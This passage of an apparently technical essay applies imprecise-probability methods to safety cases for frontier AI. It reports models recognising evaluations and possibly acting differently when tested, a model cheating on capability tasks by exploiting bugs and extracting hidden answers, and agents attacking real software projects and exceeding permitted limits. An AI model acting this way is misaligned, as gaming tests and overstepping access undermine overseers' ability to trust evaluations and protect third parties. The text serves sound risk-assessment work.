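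A regulator could still check ranges against frequencies. If an assessor gave a range from 0.1 to 0.3 for each of 200 minor incidents, about 20 to 60 of them should have happened. A range from 0 to 1 always passes this test, so the regulator would also have to compare the widths of the assessors' ranges. The aims of matching frequencies and scoring well agree for precise forecasts, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* cites work showing that they can diverge for imprecise ones.

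Scoring rules are of little use for forecasts of catastrophe itself. After a year without a catastrophe, a forecast of 0.005 has a Brier penalty of 0.000025 and a forecast of 0.0005 has a penalty of 0.00000025. The difference is negligible, although the first forecast is ten times higher. Regulators can build up a record only on events like contained incidents. A good record there is evidence about an assessor's upper probability for S, but it supports the judgement that C is at most a tenth as likely as S only if skill at forecasting incidents carries over to forecasting how they escalate.

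## Updating a set of probabilities on test results

When a test result E comes in, an assessor with a single distribution *P* applies Bayes' theorem, which makes the new probability of an event A

*P*(A | E) = *P*(A and E)/*P*(E).

An assessor with a credal set can do the same for every distribution in it. The new bounds on A are then the smallest and largest values of *P*(A | E). Walley called his version of this procedure the generalised Bayes rule, and he put it in terms of gambles. Suppose the assessor agrees to buy X at price μ if E happens, and the deal is off otherwise. The lower expectation of X given E is the price at which this conditional purchase has a lower expectation of exactly zero:

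lower *E*(I_E (X − μ)) = 0.

Updating on a test result E keeps a convex set of distributions convex. A mixture of two distributions, once updated, is a mixture of the two updated distributions, with more weight than before on whichever made E more probable. So if every corner of the set gives E a positive probability, updating the corners is enough to determine the whole updated set.

### When the evidence may have had probability zero

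The equation has a single solution only if the lower probability of E is positive. In the three-outcome example, an incident has lower probability 0, and every upper probability of catastrophe from 1/11 to 1 satisfies the corresponding equation. The two answers found earlier are the ends of this range, with natural extension giving the vacuous bound of 1 and regular extension, which first discards the distributions that gave the evidence probability zero, giving 1/11. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, adopts regular extension and calls it the most informative coherent way to update.

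Natural extension and regular extension agree whenever the assessor commits to a positive lower bound on the probability of a contained incident, even one in a million. Under natural extension, the upper probability of catastrophe after an incident therefore jumps from 1/11 to 1 when that bound drops from one in a million to zero. No reviewer would accept that such a small change matters so much, so regular extension seems the better default, provided that the assessor states in the safety case that it was used.

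Regular extension removes a distribution from the set only if it gave the evidence E a probability of zero. A distribution that gave E a probability of one in a billion stays in the set and counts for as much in the new bounds as one that gave E a probability of 0.9.

### Belief inertia

Suppose an assessor knows nothing about how often a safeguard fails, and starts with every possible distribution over its failure chance. One of these distributions puts all its weight on a chance of 0.9999. It gives a run of 1,000 clean tests a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. Because this is not zero, the distribution remains in the set and still gives the next test a 0.9999 probability of failure. Other distributions put all their weight on chances arbitrarily close to 1. The upper probability of failure therefore stays at 1 after any number of clean tests, an effect philosophers call belief inertia.

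Excluding extreme opinions from the set does not prevent belief inertia, as Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose every distribution in the set must start with an expected failure chance between 0.1 and 0.5 and give some probability to every range of chances. For any test record and any value between 0.1 and 0.5, some permitted distribution will still have that value as its expected failure chance after updating. His proof uses beta distributions, a standard family in which each prior works like a record of imaginary earlier trials. For example, a prior worth 8,000 imaginary trials with 3,600 failures has an expected failure chance of 0.45. After 1,000 tests without a failure, this falls only to 3,600/9,000 = 0.4. A prior with a longer imaginary record would move even less.

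Keeping the numbers of imaginary failures and passes within a fixed ratio of each other, as Vallinder suggests, doesn't make learning possible either. If the ratio can be as high as 9 to 1, the set contains a prior with 900,000 failures and 100,000 passes, and 1,000 clean tests lower its probability of failure only from 0.9 to 0.899. Multiplying both counts by a large enough factor brings the result as close to 0.9 as one likes.

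Vallinder's main target is a more general view, held by James Joyce, that a rational person's set contains exactly the distributions compatible with their evidence. Before any evidence arrives, nearly every distribution is compatible, because the accepted constraints, such as giving an event probability *x* on learning that its chance is *x*, apply only to conditional opinions. So every claim that could be true or false starts with bounds of 0 and 1 (or very nearly), and Vallinder argues that it keeps them until the evidence logically settles whether it is true. No test record logically implies that a model will not cause a catastrophe, so a safety case that followed this view would always have to give the probability of catastrophe as the full range from 0 to 1.

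Precise Bayesians also face the problem of stubborn priors. But their theory at most permits someone to adopt one, and any single beta prior reaches the truth eventually, whereas Joyce's view requires the assessor to keep all of them. The objection therefore applies to one premise in the main argument for credal sets, that an opinion should be no more definite than the evidence behind it, and not to credal sets themselves. Vallinder thinks a defender of sets can concede that the starting set is largely a subjective choice, or can attach weights to its members. The first option is enough for a safety case, because its author only needs permission to report a set, but the author must then defend whatever the starting set leaves out.

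Bradley replies that inertia is the right result for someone who really knows nothing. The vacuous set includes "anti-inductive" priors, which become more confident of failure each time a test is clean, and a person who can't rule those out has no reason to expect to learn from tests. If the assessor does accept that the trials are alike, so that their order is irrelevant, Bradley blames inertia on stubbornness alone. Let γ be a prior's starting probability of failure and λ the number of imaginary trials behind it. After *k* failures in *n* trials, its probability of failure on the next trial is

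(γλ + *k*)/(λ + *n*).

A cap on λ restores learning, even if γ can still be anything between 0 and 1.

### The imprecise beta model

If the cap is *s*, the bounds on the probability that the next trial fails are

*k*/(*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

This is Walley's imprecise beta model. Adding *s* extra failures to the record gives the upper bound, and adding *s* extra passes gives the lower bound. Before any trials the bounds are 0 and 1, as for a vacuous set, but the model still limits some probabilities. For instance, the probability that exactly one of the first two trials fails is at most 1/2. As trials accumulate, the bounds approach the true chance.

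| *s* | Upper bound after 1,000 clean trials | Bounds after 1 failure in 1,000 trials | Clean trials needed for an upper bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 to 0.0020 | about 1 million |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 to 0.0030 | about 2 million |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 to 0.0109 | about 10 million |

The model also avoids the earlier problem with spreading probability evenly, where the results depend on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a statistician starts by treating all categories of result as equally likely, with one imaginary trial in each. If the categories are "pass" and "fail", 1,000 trials without a failure give a failure probability of 1/1,002. If the statistician divides failures into three kinds, the same trials give 3/1,004, about three times as high. The imprecise model, with *s* = 2, gives an upper bound of 2/1,002 for failures of any kind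 under both descriptions. Bradley considers this insensitivity to description a main advantage over precise probabilities, none of which can have it.

The trials cannot be used to justify a particular value of *s*, because *s* determines how much the trials count. Bradley interprets *s* as an attitude to epistemic risk, where a person with a small *s* is willing to draw conclusions quickly. He doubts that rationality determines a single correct value. There is some reason to prefer *s* = 2 to any lower value, because the set then contains both the uniform prior (λ = 2) and the Jeffreys prior (λ = 1), two standard choices for this kind of problem, so its upper bound is at least as cautious as either. This gives no reason to prefer 2 to 3.

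The developer should not choose *s* in a safety case. The number of clean trials needed for a given bound is almost proportional to *s*, so a developer could roughly halve its testing by halving *s*. A regulator could fix *s* for all applicants before anyone runs a test, so that nobody could choose it to suit the results, though the value would still be a convention.

Another drawback of a small *s* is that it limits the weight of prior opinion. With *s* = 2, a prior opinion can carry no more weight than two trials, even when a reviewer has good theoretical reasons to expect failures or a developer has formally verified a shutdown mechanism.

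### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors of safety-critical software often know something before testing, but rarely enough to specify a full prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state one or two prior beliefs, then calculate the worst result after updating across all priors that fit those beliefs. Because the beliefs are linear constraints, these priors form a convex set, and the worst result is one end of the range that the generalised Bayes rule would give.

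The idea grew out of a problem that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In the early 1990s, British regulators had to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose main protection system ran on software. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. It was never clear how confident the assessors were in either figure. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that someone fairly confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain.

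Bishop and colleagues worked out when that is legitimate. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. The worst prior that fits this statement puts all the confidence exactly at *y* and all the doubt at 1, where the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

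An expert who is 99% confident in a failure probability of 0.00001 can therefore claim only about 0.01, which is a thousand times higher. To claim 0.001 from a belief in 0.0001, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident. The result can't be lower than the doubt *x*, however small *y* is. The sample objective for frontier AI mentioned earlier was a catastrophe probability below one in ten million per year. By this reasoning, the author would need to have less than a one in ten million chance of being wrong about the argument.

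Failure-free tests lower the worst-case failure probability quickly at first, because a single pass rules out a system that always fails. For an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the worst case starts at 0.010495 and falls to 0.000573 after 50 demands without failure. After those tests, the worst-case prior assigns the remaining 1% to a failure probability of roughly 1 in 50, which is high enough to raise the estimate but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed all 50 tests.

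After that, no number of clean demands can bring the worst-case result below *y*, which is 0.0005 here. The expert has not said how the confidence is spread below that value, so the worst prior puts all of it there. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the expert give some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is one half, for example, 10,000 clean demands bring the worst case down to about 0.0000033. They think experts would be comfortable with such a belief about a system simple enough to be entirely correct, but much less comfortable putting a number on the chance that a complex system fails extremely rarely.

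Nobody will claim that a frontier model has no faults. But the claim in an inability argument, that the model cannot cause a catastrophe at all, does have the right form. A developer could state its confidence in that claim as a probability and update it on clean test results.

### Clean miles for autonomous vehicles

The best-known numbers come from autonomous vehicles. US human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that a vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with classical 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, examined how prior knowledge would change this requirement. They assumed that every mile carries the same chance of a fatality, independent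 of the other miles, and that the test miles resemble later use.

Let ε be the engineering goal, here a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and let θ be the assessor's confidence before road testing that the vehicle meets it. The assessor wants to be able to say, with probability *c*, that the true rate is at most *p*. With no fatalities in *n* miles, the prior that makes this hardest has just two points. It puts θ exactly at ε, because among the rates that meet the goal this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where the vehicle is too dangerous but has the best chance of a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives

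*c* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Solving for *n*, and using the fact that both rates are tiny, gives

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − θ)/((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*p* − ε).

For human-level safety, *p* − ε is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. With *c* = 0.95 and θ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or about 0.75, and the result is 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, it is ln(171), or about 5.14, and the result is 476 million miles. The method matches the classical figure when θ is about one half. Even then, the two figures mean different things, because classical confidence is not the probability that the claim is true.

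The prior reduces the number of test miles required, and an assessor who began with θ = 0.95 would not need any. The figure of 69 million miles is therefore only as credible as the 90% prior confidence it assumes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They also say that nobody yet knows how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability that people want from these vehicles.

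As *p* approaches ε, the required mileage grows without limit. Below ε no mileage is enough, because the two-point prior has no probability at or below *p*, and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability of zero. This is belief inertia again, limited to the claims about which the assessor has stated no belief. Anyone who wants to argue that a system is better than its engineering goal therefore needs some confidence in a stricter figure before testing.

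The method requires many more miles after a single fatality. To support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after one fatality, with θ = 0.9, Zhao and colleagues need 3.88 billion miles, against 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. The worst prior moves the confidence θ from ε down to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible (they use 10⁻¹⁵), because a fatality is least likely at that rate. With no fatalities, this lowest rate had no effect on the result. After one fatality, lowering it to 10⁻¹⁷ would raise the requirement to about 5 billion miles, and lowering it to zero would make the claim impossible to support. Safety cases that use this method should state and justify such limits before the first failure.

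No single prior is worst for every question, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses. Before any driving, the two-point prior with θ = 0.9 gives an expected fatality rate of about 1.2 per billion miles. Another prior that fits the same stated belief, but puts the remaining 0.1 probability on certain failure, gives an expected rate of 0.1 per mile. Each gamble has its own worst distribution in a credal set, so someone who keeps only the worst prior for one question will be too optimistic about others.

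### New versions and limited periods

Developers change AI models often, and tests of one version do not automatically count for the next. The 2020 paper covers the same problem for vehicles. An assessor has 69 million clean miles on version A, just enough for the claim above, and has confidence φ that version B is no worse. If φ is 1, B needs no miles of its own. With φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million clean miles, and with φ = 0.8 it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the method cannot give B any support.

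More testing of A can even make B harder to approve. Past a certain point, the best explanation for A's failure-free record is that A is extraordinarily safe. An assessor who doubts that B is as safe must then consider that A was the exception. Zhao and colleagues call this stage "too good to be true". The same arithmetic would apply if an AI developer relied on years of safe use of an older model, although no published frontier safety case seems to use it.

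Another extension replaces the failure rate with the probability that the next period of operation will be free of mishaps. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) specify only a prior probability that the system has no relevant faults, and leave the rest of the prior open. If that probability is 0.9, a clean record supports about 94% confidence in further operation five times as long as the record. This figure assumes the worst case for the rest of the prior, which is a fault that had about a 70% chance of causing no mishap during the past operation.

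This claim is more modest than one about rates and far easier to support. It suits a safety case that covers one year of deployment. But the five-fold allowance is measured in use, not calendar time. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a fleet grows at a steady rate, a year without mishaps supports the claim for only about another year and a half. Use of AI products can grow faster. If it has doubled every three months and continues to, the allowance runs out after about 2.6 more doublings, or roughly eight months, however long the clean record is.

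### Dilation

So far, clean results have either lowered the upper bound or left it where it was. They can also raise it. Take an invented example in which a model is dangerous with probability 0.1. Safe models pass an evaluation with probability 0.9, and dangerous ones pass with an unknown probability *r*. Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(dangerous | pass) = 0.1*r*/(0.1*r* + 0.81)

*P*(dangerous | fail) = 0.1(1 − *r*)/(0.1(1 − *r*) + 0.09).

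| *r* | Dangerous, after a pass | Dangerous, after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 |

If *r* can be anything from 0 to 1, a pass turns the single probability 0.1 into a range from 0 to 0.11, and a fail turns it into a range from 0 to 0.53. The assessor knows before the test that either result will make their opinion less precise, an effect called dilation.

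Updating a set of probabilities can make free information look harmful. Suppose that launching the model gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 8.5 if it is dangerous, and that the assessor accepts a gamble only if its lowest expected value is positive. Before the test, the probability of danger is 0.1, so the expected value of launching is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 and the assessor would launch. The lowest expected value is about −0.04 after a pass and −4 after a fail. The assessor would refuse to launch after either result, and so might prefer not to run the test.

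The coherence axioms allow this. The worst value of *r* is 1 after a pass and 0 after a fail, so no single value is worst in both cases. Launching without testing is evaluated under the same *r* in both cases, so its lowest expected value can be higher than the sum of the lowest expected values of its parts. This property, superadditivity, also let a bundle of gambles be worth more than the sum of its pieces.

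Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that a result can dilate an event only if the convex set contains a distribution under which the two are independent. In the example, a pass must be a sign of safety under some members of the set and a sign of danger under others, so there is a member between them, the one with *r* = 0.9, under which it is a sign of neither. Dilation therefore happens only when the assessor does not know whether the result is evidence for or against the event.

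In their 2014 paper on dilation, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele consider whether a different updating rule or a restriction on credal sets could prevent it. One such rule keeps only the members of the set that gave the observed result the highest probability. In the example, this means *r* = 1 after a pass and *r* = 0 after a fail. The ranges disappear, but the probability of danger rises from 0.1 to 0.11 after a pass and to 0.53 after a fail. An assessor who knew that either result would raise the probability of danger should have started with a higher one, so this rule is worse than dilation. A milder rule discards members that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold. Vallinder points out that the order in which results arrive can then change the conclusion, and that the set may end up empty.

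Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler argue that the most startling examples of dilation rest on a mistake: the evidence is described as irrelevant to the event, but the set of probabilities leaves the relation between them open. An assessor who really believes that the evaluation result is irrelevant to danger should set *r* = 0.9, and the probability then stays at 0.1 after either result. Otherwise, the assessor should not be surprised to be left with questions about what the result means.

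This reply seems right for safety cases, where the missing judgement is whether dangerous models are more likely to pass than safe ones. If the assessor can defend the claim that they are not, *r* is at most 0.9. The probability that the model is dangerous then lies between 0 and 0.1 after a pass, and between 0.1 and 0.53 after a fail. Dilation no longer occurs, although the assessor still knows very little about *r*. The claim may be hard to defend if a dangerous model could recognise the evaluation and behave well during it.

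Even when dilation is ruled out, a pass may not lower the upper probability of danger. Suppose the model passes ten such evaluations, each independent of the others given whether the model is dangerous. If *r*, the probability that a dangerous model passes, can be as high as 1, the upper probability of danger rises to 0.24, because a dangerous model might pass every time while a safe one would probably fail at least once. If *r* is at most 0.9, the upper probability stays at 0.1 however many evaluations the model passes. If the assessor can show that *r* is at most 0.5, the upper probability falls to about 0.0003 after ten passes.

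## Where evaluation evidence breaks the assumptions behind the axioms

An evaluation can fail to support a safety case because its evidence is weak or because it violates a condition that the calculations need. Weak evidence, such as a short run of tests, leaves the credal set wide, and more evidence would narrow it. A violated condition is worse because the calculated bounds can be narrow and wrong, and more tests of the same kind would narrow them further without correcting them.

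The axioms apply to a fixed list of outcomes and to gambles whose rewards depend only on which outcome occurs. They assume that accepting a gamble does not change the outcome. An assessor who wants to learn about deployment from tests must also judge that the two are alike. Evaluations of frontier AI can violate each of these conditions.

### Swapping a test for real use

The imprecise beta model, like most methods for learning from repeated trials, relies on exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the trials does not affect their joint probability. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2009), in *Exchangeability and Sets of Desirable Gambles*, state it as a rule on gambles. If reordering the trials turns one gamble on their results into another, someone who considers the trials exchangeable is indifferent between the two gambles and should always be willing to swap one for the other. More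 exactly, adding such a swap to an acceptable gamble must always produce an acceptable gamble.

Suppose a model is tested once and used once in deployment. Let A be the event that it fails only in the test, and B the event that it fails only in deployment. Reordering the trials turns A into B, so an assessor who judges them exchangeable must be willing to take both I_A − I_B and I_B − I_A. Both gambles then have an expected value of zero under every distribution in the credal set, so *P*(A) = *P*(B) under each one. A reviewer can ask whether the assessor would take I_A − I_B, which loses 1 unit if the model passes the test and then fails in deployment.

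Exchangeability is a separate judgement and not one of the coherence axioms, but it can contradict other judgements in the same document. Suppose that one chapter of a safety case says that the model is at least twice as likely to fail only in deployment as to fail only in the test. Its author accepts I_B − 2 I_A. If another chapter uses a formula that assumes exchangeability, the author also accepts the swap I_A − I_B, and the sum is

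(I_B − 2 I_A) + (I_A − I_B) = −I_A.

This gamble can lose and cannot gain, so the two chapters together break the rejection axiom.

De Cooman and Quaeghebeur also prove that updating preserves exchangeability, so after an assessor has observed some of the trials, the remaining ones are still exchangeable. This simplifies calculation, but it means that an assessor who judges tests and deployment exchangeable at the start will never learn otherwise from test results. Evidence against the judgement has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of whether models can tell tests from deployment.

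### Whether models can tell, and whether it matters

Models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of deployment. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Because the researchers prompted the models to make this distinction, the scores do not show how often a model considers the question without being asked.

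Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they may be being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo later found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at very high reasoning effort and in 50.6% at maximum effort. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, made them in 27.7% of samples at very high effort. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

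A model may recognise a test without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats stated awareness as a warning sign that a test looks artificial, but adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in their internal activity. According to work cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), training may teach a model facts about evaluations that make it behave more safely in them without mentioning a test.

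Exchangeability depends on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings, and another in which stated awareness had limited effect on behaviour. But when researchers artificially raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested, safety-relevant behaviour shifted, though the size and direction of the shift varied from model to model. The first study's 1% threshold is also too loose for this purpose. A difference of 0.9% would count as no gap, yet it is several times larger than the failure bound of 0.002 that 1,000 clean trials give in the beta model with *s* = 2.

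The difference could also make test results too alarming. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked external software projects. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, the results overstate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models exceeded their permitted limits after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated.

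A test can remain valid even if the model suspects it is being tested. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. If a task looks like a test even in deployment, and the model meets such tasks as often there as in evaluation, the suspicion is equally common in both and the test remains representative. A more realistic environment can reduce suspicion caused by the environment. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the study's simulation from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research were still recognisable as simulations, and a safety case about catastrophe needs those scenarios most.

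An assessor who wants to treat tests and deployment as exchangeable has to defend that judgement, although the studies do not prove that the two differ for every model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A safety case would also have to state what happens to the bounds if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

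### What a partial repair costs

An assessor who cannot defend full exchangeability may still be able to defend a weaker judgement: a fraction ε of deployment may go in any way at all, and the rest resembles the tests. If the tests give an upper bound *b* on the chance of failure, the bound for a randomly chosen use in deployment becomes

(1 − ε)*b* + ε.

With *b* = 0.002 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.01198, or about 0.012. Allowing for 1% of untested behaviour makes the bound about six times as high.

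More testing does little to lower the repaired bound. A million clean trials would reduce *b* to about 0.000002, but the bound would still be slightly above 0.01. Under the weaker judgement, the tests still provide weak evidence despite the violated condition, but the missing evidence is about ε, and only research on how tests differ from deployment can supply it.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how large the effect might be. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original models, and an automated monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour. The beta model with *s* = 2 gives an upper bound of 36/54,220, or about 0.0007, on the probability of such a flag. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. An assessor who treated those 9.6% as untested would get an upper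 bound of about 0.097. OpenAI did not make this calculation, which is only an illustration. It is probably too pessimistic, since a model that mentions a test is not necessarily about to misbehave, but nobody has published evidence for treating a smaller fraction as untested.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had expressed any awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A safety case could use this to argue that Astra is safer than Sol on such tasks, unless the models differ in how much awareness they leave unexpressed.

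### One model, three time horizons

An evaluation can also leave it unclear what the assessor is uncertain about. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how one scores such runs:

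| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

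If a convex credal set contains the distributions behind all three figures, it must also contain their mixtures, and it is hard to say what a mixture of scoring rules would describe. Averaging 11.3 and 270 hours gives about 141 hours, but no rule produces this figure and no discovery about Sol could show that it was right. A mixture of two experts' opinions makes sense for somebody who wonders which expert is correct, but a scoring rule is a convention, and it isn't correct or incorrect until someone says what the score is for.

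This is a violated condition, because a gamble on whether Sol's time horizon exceeds 40 hours has no definite reward until the parties agree on a rule. The remedy is to ask a more exact question. Suppose that in 100 runs of some invented task, a model succeeds honestly in 30, fails honestly in 40 and cheats in 30. Two questions then have straightforward answers:

- How often does the model produce an honest solution as it now behaves? In 30% of runs.
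- How often does it get a result that the scorer accepts, by whatever means? In 60% of runs, if every attempt to cheat works.

An assessor might instead want to know how often the model could solve the task honestly if it tried. That rate is 0.3 + 0.3*f*, where *f* is the unknown fraction of the cheating runs in which the model would have succeeded without cheating, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Discarding the cheating runs gives 30/70, or about 0.43, which is right if the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others.

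A convex set is appropriate for this last question. Every value between 0.3 and 0.6 corresponds to some value of *f*, which is a fact about the model. The range is wide here because the evidence is weak, and further tests could help to establish *f*, for instance by closing the loopholes and running the task again.

How an assessor should treat cheating in an evaluation depends on the safety case's claim. If the claim is that a model could not automate AI research, the assessor should ask what the model could do without cheating. If the claim is that the model could not break out of a restricted environment, the assessor has good reason to count cheating as success, because finding forbidden routes is itself the dangerous capability.

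### From novices in 2025 to skilled actors

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help, so their results have to carry over to other people as well as other models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with access to language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

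The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. With so few completions, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

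This kind of sampling error reflects weak evidence, and a larger trial would reduce it. With ten times as many participants and the same completion rates, the interval around 0.79 would shrink to roughly 0.54 to 1.15. A developer could then say with some confidence that mid-2025 models gave novices little help in finishing the sequence.

A larger trial would not make these participants more like the people a safety case must consider. To apply the interval to a skilled actor with a newer model, an assessor must treat that actor as exchangeable with the novices, and Hong and colleagues give several reasons not to. Experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, whereas 40% of the novices with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. The 2025 models often misled participants when analysing genetic sequences, and newer tools make fewer errors on that task. The researchers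 warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Other differences could make the interval overstate the risk, since the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

An assessor could handle this by adding a separate judgement about transfer, for example that the relevant ratio for skilled actors with a new model is at most three times the ratio for novices in 2025. Even if they treat 2.62 as a firm limit on the novice ratio, the upper bound becomes 3 × 2.62, or about 7.9. The factor of three is invented, and nothing in the trial supports it, but reviewers can challenge it because it is stated separately. A safety case that quoted only 2.62 would implicitly use a factor of one.

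### Hazards that nobody listed

The three-outcome example assumes that N, S and C cover every possible outcome. If C includes only catastrophes that the assessor has thought of, the list is incomplete and its probabilities need not add up to 1. All the axioms depend on a complete list, because a gamble has no defined reward in an outcome that is missing from it.

The usual repair adds a catch-all outcome U, "something we did not foresee". Suppose that the assessor is willing to say that U has probability at most *u*. They then accept *u* − I_U as well as 0.005 − I_C, and by the addition axiom they accept the sum

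(0.005 − I_C) + (*u* − I_U) = (0.005 + *u*) − I_(C or U).

If an unforeseen event might be catastrophic, the upper probability of catastrophe rises from 0.005 to 0.005 + *u*, and the lower probability of a year without serious incident falls from 0.945 to 0.945 − *u*. The upper probability of any other harm that an unforeseen event might cause also rises by *u*, however strong the evidence about the listed hazards.

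The catch-all restores the axioms but leaves the assessor with very weak evidence about *u*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Recent lists have also grown quickly. OpenAI's card for Astra tracks 11 categories of misaligned behaviour in internal coding, up from 6 in earlier cards. The company is developing tests of unintended communication between agents, drawing on what it observed when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. AISI likewise built its test of attacks on outside software projects after models had attacked real ones.

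Incident logs can give a rough idea of how often new kinds of incident occur. A standard method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind as the proportion of logged incidents that are the only one of their kind. If 4 of 200 logged incidents are the only one of their kind, the next incident has about a 2% chance of being of a new kind. The estimate again relies on exchangeability, and it doesn't measure how severe new kinds of incident will be.

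The assessor also needs a way to revise the probabilities after a surprise. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule that they call reverse Bayesianism. When people discover a new possibility, they should reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, which keeps the ratios among them unchanged. If N, S and C had probabilities 0.97, 0.028 and 0.002, and the assessor assigns 0.01 to a newly discovered outcome, the old figures become 0.9603, 0.02772 and 0.00198. The assessor's judgement that C is at most a tenth as likely as S still holds.

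The rule does not determine how much probability to assign to the new outcome. It also seems wrong when the discovery is evidence about the old outcomes. For example, an assessor who learns that AI agents can secretly coordinate has found a new hazard and has also learned that a contained incident may escalate more easily than they thought. They should then revise the ratio of C to S, which the rule would keep fixed.

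### When one release changes the risk of another

A company that releases an AI system affects what happens, unlike someone who bets on a horse race and has no effect on which horse wins.

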